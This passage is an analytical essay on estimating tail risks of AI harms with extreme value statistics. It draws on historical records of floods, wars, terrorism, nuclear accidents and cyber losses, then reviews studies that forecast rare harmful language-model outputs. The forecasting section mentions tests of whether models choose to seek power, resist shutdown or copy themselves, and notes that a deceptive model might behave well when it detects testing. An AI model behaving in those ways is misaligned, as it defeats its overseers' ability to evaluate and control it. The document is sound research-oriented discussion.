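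Incident counts are compatible with rapid growth in AI use, but they don't establish whether it doubles every year. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites totals from Stanford University's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, growth of about 56% a year. Crash reports for light self-driving vehicles roughly doubled from 148 in 2022 to 295 in 2023, then rose to 495 in 2024 and fell to 434 in 2025, according to the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). Both series count incidents, not use, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the AI Incident Database also revises its totals for past years. If exposure grew by 56% a year instead of doubling, the next decade would have about 85 times as much use as the last, and the chance of exceeding 5,000 deaths would be about 8% with an adjusted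 ξ of 1.

### How many blocks would be enough

To narrow the 95% interval for ξ to ±0.1, we need 1.96 × 0.78ξ/√k to equal 0.1. At ξ = 1 this gives

k = (1.96 × 0.78/0.1)² ≈ 234

independent maxima, or about 58 years of quarters. The number depends on the method and on the tail:

| Case | Maxima needed for ±0.1 | Years of quarterly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0.5, two-parameter Fréchet fit | 59 | 15 |
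| ξ = 1, the same fit with sliding blocks | about 190 | 48 |
| ξ = 1, the same fit with disjoint blocks | 234 | 58 |
| ξ = 1, full GEV fit | about 580 | 145 |

The first row is less encouraging than it looks, because an error of 0.1 is proportionally larger when ξ is 0.5 than when it is 1. Even at ξ = 1, with the 5-death level known exactly, an interval of ±0.1 means the chance of more than 5,000 deaths in a quarter could be anywhere from about 1 in 86,000 to 1 in 21,000.

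Monthly blocks would cut the 58 years to about 20, but more blocks would have no deaths, and clusters would more often spill from one block into the next. If deaths really occurred in only 12% of quarters, an analyst using only the quarters with deaths would need 384 of them, which would take about 800 years to collect. More frequent deaths would shorten the wait, but the process that produces them would still have to stay the same for decades, and AI developers replace their models every few months.

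## What longer records of wars, attacks, accidents and floods show

Other hazards have longer records than AI, with severity measured in natural units such as millimetres of rain, deaths or dollars. Analysts have extrapolated from these records to events much larger than most of those recorded. In a few cases, an event of that size later happened, so we can check the method against it.

### The Venezuelan rain of 1999

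On 15 December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day at Maiquetía airport on Venezuela's coast, almost three times the previous record. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) cites an estimate of 30,000 deaths, although according to *One Thousand, Ten Thousand, Fifty Thousand Dead* (Caracas Chronicles, 2019) the true number will never be known. Simple extreme value analyses before the disaster had given no particular cause for concern.

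*A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) collects the return periods that different models give for this event. Every row except the last uses only data from before the disaster.

| Model | Return period of the 1999 rainfall, in years |
|---|---|
| Gumbel, yearly maxima, maximum likelihood | 17,600,000 |
| Gumbel, yearly maxima, Bayesian | 2,170,000 |
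| GEV, yearly maxima, maximum likelihood | 4,280 |
| GEV, yearly maxima, Bayesian | 660 |
| Daily data, one season, Bayesian | 260 |
| Daily data, two seasons, Bayesian | 130 |
| The same, with the 1999 event included | 70 |

The first row comes from the Gumbel distribution, which fixes ξ at zero and which hydrologists often use out of habit. If the old record of roughly 140 mm was about a 50-year event, this fit implied that rainfall became ten times rarer with every extra 50 mm. Estimating ξ from the data reduced the return period by a factor of about 4,000.

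The Bayesian step averages the probability of the event over all the parameter values that fit the record. Suppose two values of ξ fit equally well, and the event has a return period of 100,000 years under one and 300 years under the other. The average yearly probability is then about 1 in 600, because the heavier tail contributes nearly all of it. Maximum likelihood uses only the best-fitting value, so it leaves out heavier tails that fit almost as well.

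A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior distribution for ξ. Sisson and colleagues used flat priors where they could. For the daily data, they centred the prior on zero and found that any sensible width gave much the same answer. The shorter return periods therefore came from accounting for uncertainty, not from expert knowledge about rain. In Bayesian terms, a Gumbel fit is an extremely strong prior, since it assumes ξ is exactly zero whatever the data.

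The last improvement came from using daily rainfall and letting the tail differ between two seasons. Under that model, the chance of such an event within 50 years was about one in three. Sisson and colleagues then estimated the number of seasons from the data, because fixing it at two could be criticized as a convenient choice. Two seasons had 87% of the posterior probability, and the return period stayed at 130 years.

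The reanalysis also looks better than it is because the researchers knew which event they had to explain when they chose their improvements, and they studied this station because a disaster had happened there. Among 90 independent stations with 48 years of data each, we would expect about one to see an event with a return period of 4,280 years, so the flood doesn't refute the plain GEV fit. Under the Gumbel fit, we would need about 370,000 such stations to expect one flood this rare.

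In Puerto Rico, a Gumbel forecast based on data from before 1961 put the 100-year rainfall near the town of Ponce at 12 to 14 inches in 24 hours, but more than 22 inches fell in October 1985. In Nicaragua, the Gumbel model gave the 1998 level of Lake Managua, after Hurricane Mitch, a return period of about 820,000 years, compared with 916 years for the GEV and 311 years for a Bayesian version of the GEV. The estimated ξ was only 0.21, with a standard error of 0.11, so allowing for even a mildly heavy tail can change the estimated return period by a factor of about a thousand.

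Sueveges and Davison (2012), in *A case study of a "Dragon-King"*, blame the Venezuelan failure on poor treatment of clusters as well as inaccurate modelling of the tail. Clustering mattered because the rain lasted from 14 to 16 December. They explained the data reasonably well with a seasonally varying mixture of several types of rainfall cluster. Part of the cluster is missing from the record because the storm broke the rain gauge and nobody measured the next day's total.

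### Wars and a finite population

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They fitted a generalized Pareto curve to the 331 that killed more than 25,000 and estimated ξ at 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12. That corresponds to an α between about 0.57 and 0.80, so the fitted curve has an infinite mean.

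Some of the death tolls are very uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million, and even the usual figure of 13 million could be ten times too high. Historians also group a century or more of fighting under one name, such as the Mongol invasions. This raises the same problem as counting the two 737 MAX crashes as one incident. Cirillo and Taleb considered splitting long conflicts into 25-year pieces but acknowledged that any length is arbitrary.

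These problems barely affect the estimate of ξ, because it is based on hundreds of events. Cirillo and Taleb drew death tolls at random between the lowest and highest estimates and got nearly the same ξ. When they resampled the conflicts 100,000 times, ξ fell to 1 or below in less than 0.5% of the samples. Scaling death tolls to the 2015 world population changes individual events much more, but raises ξ only to 1.59. The An Lushan rebellion's 13 million deaths, for example, become about 390 million, more than the 230 million or so for the Second World War.

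To allow for the fact that no war can kill more people than exist, Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale. With L as the lowest severity in the fit and H as the world population of 7.2 billion, they replace each death toll Y with

φ(Y) = L − H · log[ (H − Y)/(H − L) ].

The transformation barely changes small values of Y, so 73 million deaths become 73.4 million. It changes large values much more. 3.6 billion deaths become 5 billion, and φ(Y) goes to infinity as Y approaches the whole population, H. Because the transformed values have no upper limit, an ordinary heavy-tailed distribution can describe them. Reversing the transformation then gives a distribution of actual deaths with a maximum of H.

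From this they calculate a "shadow mean", the average death toll under the fitted curve, which allows for wars worse than any so far. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths in today's terms, the shadow mean is 37 million, about twice the recorded average of 18 million. (Their printed formula and parameters give closer to 30 million.) The recorded average is too low because the record probably doesn't yet include the worst wars that the curve allows.

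The transformation prevents death tolls larger than the world's population, but it also makes a strong assumption about tolls just below that limit. With the published parameters, about 1 in 1,400 of these conflicts would kill more than 99% of humanity. Cutting off the untransformed curve at 7.2 billion instead gives about 1 in 87,000. Both versions have the same limit and fit the recorded wars equally well. No war has killed more than 19% of the world's population, so we can't tell from the data which version is closer to the truth.

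Long records also don't settle whether the process that produces these events has changed. Conflicts with more than 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random at that rate, there is about a 52% chance of going 60 years without one, so the decades without such a war are only weak evidence that they have become rarer.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, reached a similar conclusion from different data. The data, described in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and each caused between 1,000 and 16.6 million battle deaths. In Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think*, Clauset says the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century to be statistically unusual. In Nautilus'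 *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset gives a range of 100 to 140 years and adds that a model that included who fought and why might shorten it.

Clauset's test uses only the dates and sizes of wars, so it can't rule out that nuclear deterrence or trade made large wars less likely. It shows only that a 180-year record is too short to detect such a change from dates and sizes alone.

### Terrorist attacks and the choice of tail

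The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next-largest attack in the database that Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used. They asked how likely an attack of that size had been, given 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Their method has four steps:

1. Remove the 2001 attack, so that it can't influence the estimate of its own probability.
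2. Draw a new record of the same length at random, with replacement, from the remaining attacks.
3. Fit a tail to the attacks with at least ten deaths and calculate the chance that at least one attack reaches 2,749.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, average the results and use their spread as an interval.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting point chosen by the data | 35% | 18% to 67% |
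| Power law from ten deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The power law has an α of about 1.4 (the paper gives 2.4, the exponent for attacks of exactly a given size). Likelihood tests couldn't distinguish it from the two alternatives, so the choice of tail alone leaves the answer uncertain by a factor of three. This range is modest because the extrapolation is short. With the 2001 attack removed, the largest remaining event is a 2007 bombing in Iraq that killed about 500 people, and the curve has to extend to only 5.5 times that size.

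Under all three models, the attack was not a freak event. But the estimated chance also depends on how attacks are grouped. When Clauset and Woodard fitted separate tails for different weapons and combined them, the chance rose to 56%. International attacks made up only 12% of the record but had an α of about 0.93, and the chance estimated from them alone was 48%. Estimates from a database that mixes self-driving cars, deepfakes and chatbots could depend much more on grouping.

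They also forecast the chance of another attack as large as the one in New York between 2012 and 2021. The three models put it at 19% to 46% with 2,000 deadly attacks a year, about the level of 2007, at 4% to 12% with 400 a year, and at 64% to 94% with 10,000. The forecasts depended more on the number of attacks than on the shape of the tail, and that number was very hard to predict, having risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. The share of attacks that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%, which is some evidence that severity was more stable than frequency.

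A decade of data can hardly test these forecasts. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of seeing no such event in a decade is 54% under the power law and 81% under the lognormal, so seeing none would favour the lognormal by only 1.5 to 1.

*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from previous history alone and doubts that forecasts over the time scales involved are useful. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2014) replies that the worldwide distribution of attack sizes is smooth even though chance events shape each attack, and takes this as a sign that small attacks carry information about large ones. This smoothness supports extrapolation only if the largest attacks arise in the same way as the rest.

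### Nuclear accidents and dragon kings

That condition may not hold for nuclear accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They measured losses in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for about 60% of the total cost.

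The distribution of accident costs changed around 1980, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Among accidents that cost more than $20 million, the median fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. It fell off exponentially before 1980, while the 59 later accidents fit a power law with an α of about 0.55. Better safety systems may have prevented moderate accidents without preventing the worst ones, although the researchers think that companies also began to report more small accidents. An analyst in 1980 with three decades of data would have fitted an exponential tail, which would have been wrong for the next three decades.

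Extrapolation can also fail because the largest events have a different cause from the smaller ones. *Dragon-kings* (2012) uses the term "dragon-kings" for extremes that result from amplifying mechanisms that are not fully active in smaller events. In a reactor, such a mechanism could be a chain of failures that operators can no longer stop. Dragon-kings are more common or larger than a curve fitted to the other events would suggest.

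The evidence is clearer when accidents are measured by radiation than by money. Wheatley and colleagues used a logarithmic scale of radiation released, on which the smaller accidents follow a straight line. Four accidents (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym) form a tight group between 7 and 8, well above that line. A model with a separate group for them fits better than one without (p = 0.04). But the test uses only 15 accidents, and Wheatley and colleagues chose it after seeing the group.

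For financial damage, a test of the three largest accidents gave p-values around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) still concludes from the two kinds of evidence that the largest accidents are dragon kings, but notes that the shape of the data weakens some of its tests. With so few large accidents, it is hard to tell whether a separate mechanism produced them or the tail is just slightly heavier.

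The distinction has a large effect on the forecast. The yearly damage with a 1% chance of being exceeded is $54 billion in the model with the lowest accident rate and no dragon kings, and $332 billion in the model with the highest rate and a heavier tail for the largest accidents. The second model implies a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, though the paper describes the estimation uncertainty as "tremendous".

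Some nuclear experts reject this approach. They argue that every reactor is different and that the industry corrects its designs after each accident, so the record describes plants that no longer exist. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in the losses of companies that also learn from accidents. Accidents per reactor fell substantially from the 1970s and then levelled off after Chernobyl, which partly supports the critics. The severity data don't support them, because the tail got heavier over the same period.

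The nuclear record also shows how a rating scale can hide the tail. The International Nuclear Event Scale stops at 7, but Fukushima would be between 10 and 11 if its rating matched its cost. Each level is supposed to represent about ten times as much radiation as the one below, but costs rise by a factor of only about 2.7 per level. Fewer than half of the accidents had a published score, so estimating a tail required going back and recording the damage in dollars.

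### Cyber losses

Cyberattacks and software failures are probably the closest match to AI incidents, since one flaw in shared software can harm thousands of organisations at once. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to find claims with a common cause and grouped more than 5,000 of them into over 150 events with at least two victims each. They checked 600 claims by hand and found four errors.

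Insurance payments are a poor measure of severity because deductibles exclude small losses and policy limits cap large payments. Henderson and colleagues therefore counted victims, giving more weight to years with fewer claims. Another researcher had classed four events in the period as catastrophes, with losses of around $1 billion or more, and all four were among the ten largest by this measure. The fitted α is 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times rarer. The power law passed a goodness-of-fit test, but a lognormal and a power law with a cutoff fitted at least as well.

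They then extrapolated from the largest event in the data, a 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer software MOVEit.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Average estimated return period, in years | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 |
| 100 | 206 | 621 |
| 1,000 | 906 | 4,486 |

If MOVEit cost $2 billion, an event 100 times larger would cost $200 billion. The paper, written from an insurer's point of view, concludes that such a loss would be massive but that the global insurance market could absorb it.

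The table makes large events look rarer than the same calculations imply, because it averages return periods instead of probabilities. Suppose two equally plausible fits give return periods of 50 and 1,000 years. The average return period is 525 years, but the average yearly probability is about 1 in 95. The Venezuelan reanalysis averaged probabilities, which is the right choice for estimating the chance of a disaster next year.

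Older events also cast doubt on the forecast. The model predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, nine events between 1998 and 2026 were that large. Henderson and colleagues answer that 82% of the losses in that longer record came from 1998 to 2004, and that if the MOVEit baseline is set slightly higher, only one event since 2005 is ten times larger. So the forecast is reasonable if the era of giant computer worms is over, but far too optimistic if it could return.

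The number of victims is also an imperfect measure of financial loss. If the loss grows as the number of victims to the power 0.8, for example because large breaches cost less per record, α for financial loss is 0.93 instead of 0.74. A loss 100 times larger would then be about 70 times rarer, instead of 30 times.

### Infinite means in practice

Three of these records have an estimated α below 1. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list similar results from many other studies:

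| Losses | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Wind catastrophes | about 0.7 |
| Fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 |

Such fits often, but not always, imply an infinite mean. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* estimates ξ at 0.4 for monetary losses from climate disasters, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.68, which corresponds to an α of about 2.5 and a finite mean. Deaths in the same data have a heavier tail but also a finite mean. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that no dataset can prove that an infinite-mean model generated it, even where such a model fits best.

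An α below 1 has practical consequences despite the finite world. Chen and Wang warn that many standard results fail or even reverse. Sharing risk is a simple example. If two insurers split two independent losses equally, each insurer's loss exceeds a very high level x when one of the losses exceeds about 2x. The chance of this is

2 · C · (2x)^(−α) = 2^(1−α) · C · x^(−α).

Sharing halves each insurer's chance of a huge loss when α = 2, but raises it by about 41% when α = 0.5. Spreading the risk of extreme AI harms over many insurers could therefore make each of them less safe, at least until losses approach their upper limit or a contract caps them.

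### Do unbounded curves overstate the largest losses?

Critics conclude that a power law must exaggerate the largest events, because it gives some probability to a war with 16 billion deaths or a loss greater than all the money in the world. In its section on wars, *Forecasting* (2020) accepts the premise and calls the infinite mean of war deaths only apparent, but it still recommends extreme value theory for estimating the tail.

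The limit matters more for death tolls closer to it. If we cut a power law off at a maximum H, the chance of exceeding x falls by a fraction of about (x/H)^α. With α = 1 and H at 8 billion people, the chance of more than 5,000 deaths falls by less than one part in a million, and the chance of more than 800 million deaths falls by 10%. A physical limit is therefore almost irrelevant to the thresholds in California's law, but important for estimates of human extinction.

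The limit matters much more for the mean. For nuclear accidents, Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year if nothing can be worse than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the maximum is ten times higher. Nobody knows the right maximum, and Wheatley and colleagues note that contaminating a city such as New York could cost tens of trillions of dollars. Chen and Wang caution that imposing a bound can give varying or misleading results.

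Hydrologists raised the same objection to Sisson and colleagues, whose model for San Juan in Puerto Rico implied that well over a metre of rain could fall in a day once in 1,000 years. Sisson and colleagues tried a GEV curve cut off at a fixed maximum, and the estimated parameters hardly changed. They recommend the cutoff only when the maximum is known, because the ordinary curve can be fitted without assuming whether a maximum exists.

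Feedback is a better argument for a lighter tail, because it can limit losses long before they reach any physical maximum. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that had heard about other victims switched off their computers to avoid infection. Henderson and colleagues suggest that reactions like this make their own estimates too pessimistic. But feedback can also make a large event larger, as it does in dragon kings. The small events in a record don't show which kind of feedback will dominate in a catastrophe, so there is no general reason to shift the curve in either direction.

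### What the AI record lacks

These records differ from one another in length and in how far the analysts extrapolated:

| Hazard | Data behind the tail estimate | Size of the target event relative to the largest in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in Venezuela | 48 yearly maxima | 3 times |
| Wars | 331 conflicts | about 100 times, for the whole world population |
| Terrorist attacks | roughly 1,000 attacks with ten or more deaths | 5.5 times |
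| Nuclear accidents | 59 accidents | the same size |
| Cyber events | over 150 events, less those below the fitted tail | up to 1,000 times |

Estimates are most credible when the target is close in size to events already on record. For AI, a target of 5,000 deaths is about 14 times the combined toll of the two 737 MAX crashes. If we leave out those crashes and the contested military strikes, a quarter's worst incident typically causes one or two deaths, and the target is thousands of times larger.

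The other records also give a severity for nearly every event in the fit, though some figures are rough. Most can also be checked against other information. Clauset and Woodard got similar results from a second terrorism database, and Wheatley and colleagues could divide the number of accidents by the number of reactors operating each year. Meteorologists already knew that Venezuela has a wet and a dry season, so the rainfall model could include both, and the data supported that structure. AI has no reliable count of use and no comparable theory of when severe incidents happen.

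An analyst could use these hazards to set a prior on ξ. The estimates are about 1.5 for wars, 0.7 for attacks, 1.8 for nuclear accidents and 1.4 for cyber events, with a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 0.47. If the AI record alone gave a ξ of 1, adding this prior to ten good yearly maxima would move the estimate to 1.08 and shorten the interval by only about 12%. With just five quarters that have any deaths, as in the worked example, the estimate would move to 1.17 and the prior would have almost as much weight as the data. The result would then depend heavily on the untested assumption that AI harms resemble wars and reactor accidents.

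## Forecasts of rare AI behaviour from controlled tests

Unlike hydrologists and historians of war, AI developers can rerun the process they are studying. A developer can send a language model 100,000 queries, use the first thousand to forecast the worst results among the rest, and then check the forecast. Several research groups have done this with extreme value theory or similar methods. They estimate how often a model will do something harmful when it answers far more queries than anyone has tested, which is a narrower question than how severe incidents will be.

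### Extending a line through the ten worst queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses a thousand times may still get a harmful answer the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Every test query has one, even if the test produces no harmful answers at all. Their method has five steps:

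1. Draw the test queries from the same source as the deployment queries.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A probability can't exceed 1, but the score has no upper limit.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

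Step 3 serves the same purpose as the transformation that Cirillo and Taleb applied to death tolls. Step 4 assumes that the scores have an exponential tail, which is the Gumbel case with ξ fixed at zero. That assumption failed badly for the Venezuelan rain. Jones and colleagues justify it partly by analogy with training, where a model's average error falls as a power of the effort put in. Drawing more queries is a bit like searching with more effort. The analogy makes the assumption plausible for these scores, but confirming it requires data.

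Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that the line gives a probability of one in a billion for the worst of 100 queries and one in a million for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has fallen from 9 to 6, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues at that rate:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
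|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30% |

A developer who saw only the first two rows might conclude that the model was safe. The later rows depend heavily on the slope. If the factor were three quarters instead of two thirds, the worst of a million queries would have a probability of 1 in 340.

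Jones and colleagues use the line for three forecasts:

- The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries. It is a block maximum, with n queries as the block.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

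Aggregate risk can be high even when each query looks safe. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a million independent queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological information. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries that might draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues usually defined the behaviour as producing one specified sentence, or a key word in it, because software can calculate the probability of specified text without sampling any answers. They forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries from test sets of 100 to 1,000. They also forecast the aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries, which required reusing queries from the same pool.

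They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. In this test, the 100,000 "queries" were different standing instructions, each given to the model before it answered multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average logarithmic errors as factors and compares the method with a simpler one that fits a normal curve to all the scores.

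| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.3 |
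| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | factor of 11 | factor of 12,500 |

The forecasts in the second column are much better than those in the third, which supports the basic idea of extreme value theory that the highest values are a better guide to the tail than the bulk of the data. Their absolute accuracy is mixed. Forecasts of the worst-query risk for dangerous information were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the average error of 47 reflects a minority of very large misses. The error for misaligned choices is small partly because in some cases, test instructions had already made the model likely to choose the bad option. When no test instruction had pushed the probability of that choice above 50%, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5.

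The direction of the errors also matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The line underestimated the worst-query risk for dangerous information 34% of the time, while the simpler curve did so 72% of the time. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 full answers to each of 10,000 queries. When the worst elicitation probability rose from below 50% in the test set to above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted the rise three times out of four.

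These extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries too, but a pool of 100,000 is too small to check this.

### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, repeated the forecast on real user prompts labelled "toxic", this time for the behaviour of starting a reply with an offensive word. The line underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050, and the forecast was still about 60 times too low.

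They trace the error to three sources. The first is noise in the few highest scores, which on average makes the forecast too high. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second is curvature. The forecast is too low if the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, and too high if it is lighter.

The third source is a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The line then describes ordinary queries accurately but doesn't account for those that use the trick. This is the dragon-king problem from the nuclear record, and a better curve can't solve it if ordinary scores carry no information about the trick.

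Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until the line predicts its worst results. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A predictable model can still be unsafe. When they trained without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a risk score, and the worst-case risk also fell when they used it.

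An analyst could also estimate ξ instead of fixing it at zero, but this is difficult even with abundant data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared the tails of toxicity scores for four models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.01.

The scale of the score caused a bigger problem. Zhou's scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, but fits to them gave a ξ of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean they had no upper limit. After a transformation that removed the limit, and with a higher threshold, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. The apparent tail depended on the choice of numerical scale, as it did with the severity ratings in the incident databases.

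Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models with light tails takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, or about 31,400 prompts. The whole record of rated AI incidents has only 1,498 entries.

### Estimating tail risk without finding the bad input

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* introduced the aim of estimating a model's tail risk without first finding an input that triggers a catastrophic output. The usual approach is to search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to. This search can fail when such inputs are extremely rare, or when a deceptive model detects that it is being tested and behaves well. The paper instead proposed estimating the probability of a catastrophic output from the model's internal workings.

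Suppose a catastrophe requires twenty internal features to be active at once, and each is active for one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to detect by sampling. But if a single cause switched on all twenty, the true probability would be one in a hundred. The researchers acknowledged that their methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate to compensate.

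Wu and Hilton (2024) reported the first full tests in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. For three small models, they studied the probability that a random input would make a particular word fragment the model's top-ranked output. They chose fragments with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, and tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 model runs. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better than both. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if it can find examples of the behaviour.

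Later work has mostly improved the search for rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one input in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of the inputs at each level reaches the next, the probability of reaching the fourth level is one in 10,000. No step requires many samples.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same idea to whole responses and to models whose internals they can't see. They estimate the chance that a response exceeds a given length or degree of repetition, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts are artificial strings of word fragments, and the researchers warn that their results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

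### Paraphrases on both sides of the test

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, instead of the single specified sentence that Jones and colleagues mostly used. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sample answers from this unsafe version, and give each harmful answer a weight:

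risk of a query ≈ average of [ P(answer from original model) / P(answer from unsafe model) ], counting harmless answers as zero.

If the unsafe version of the model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

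Their first experiment shows why such estimates are needed. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

To study a wider range of queries, Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests. The model refused to reword four of them, leaving 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, or 7,725 queries. Rewording alone could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% under the riskiest paraphrase.

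They then assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases at random to an evaluation set and 70% to a "deployment" set. From the evaluation set they estimated F(τ), the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, and forecast the chance that at least one of n deployment queries would exceed τ as

1 − F(τ)^n.

They report that this predicted the worst-case risk well at several thresholds. They acknowledge that the formula is the exact one for independent events and doesn't use the limit theorem. It can't extrapolate beyond the riskiest query in the evaluation set, because F is 1 from there upwards, which makes the forecast zero. Yet the riskiest of all 7,725 paraphrases has a 70% chance of being in the deployment set. The deployment set is also only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, so this is a much easier test than going from 1,000 queries to 90,000.

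Another problem is that the split almost certainly puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides. Angell and colleagues describe the split as random and mention no grouping by original request. Under such a split, an average request has seven or eight of its 25 paraphrases in the evaluation set and the rest in the deployment set, and the chance that all 25 land on the same side is only about 1 in 7,500.

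The way queries are split between the evaluation and deployment sets can determine whether a forecast is correct. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 25 paraphrases of one request exceed the threshold and no other query does. With a random split, the evaluation set contains several of the 25, and the forecast is close to 100%, which is correct. If all paraphrases of a request have to stay in the same set, the forecast is wrong wherever the risky request is placed. If it is in the evaluation set, the forecast is close to 100% but the deployment set contains no query above the threshold. If it is in the deployment set, the forecast is zero but that set contains all 25.

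The real data are less extreme, since paraphrases of one request can differ widely in risk. But the experiment mainly tests forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, so its success doesn't show that the method works for requests nobody has thought of. Keeping all paraphrases of a request on the same side of the train-test split would be a better test.

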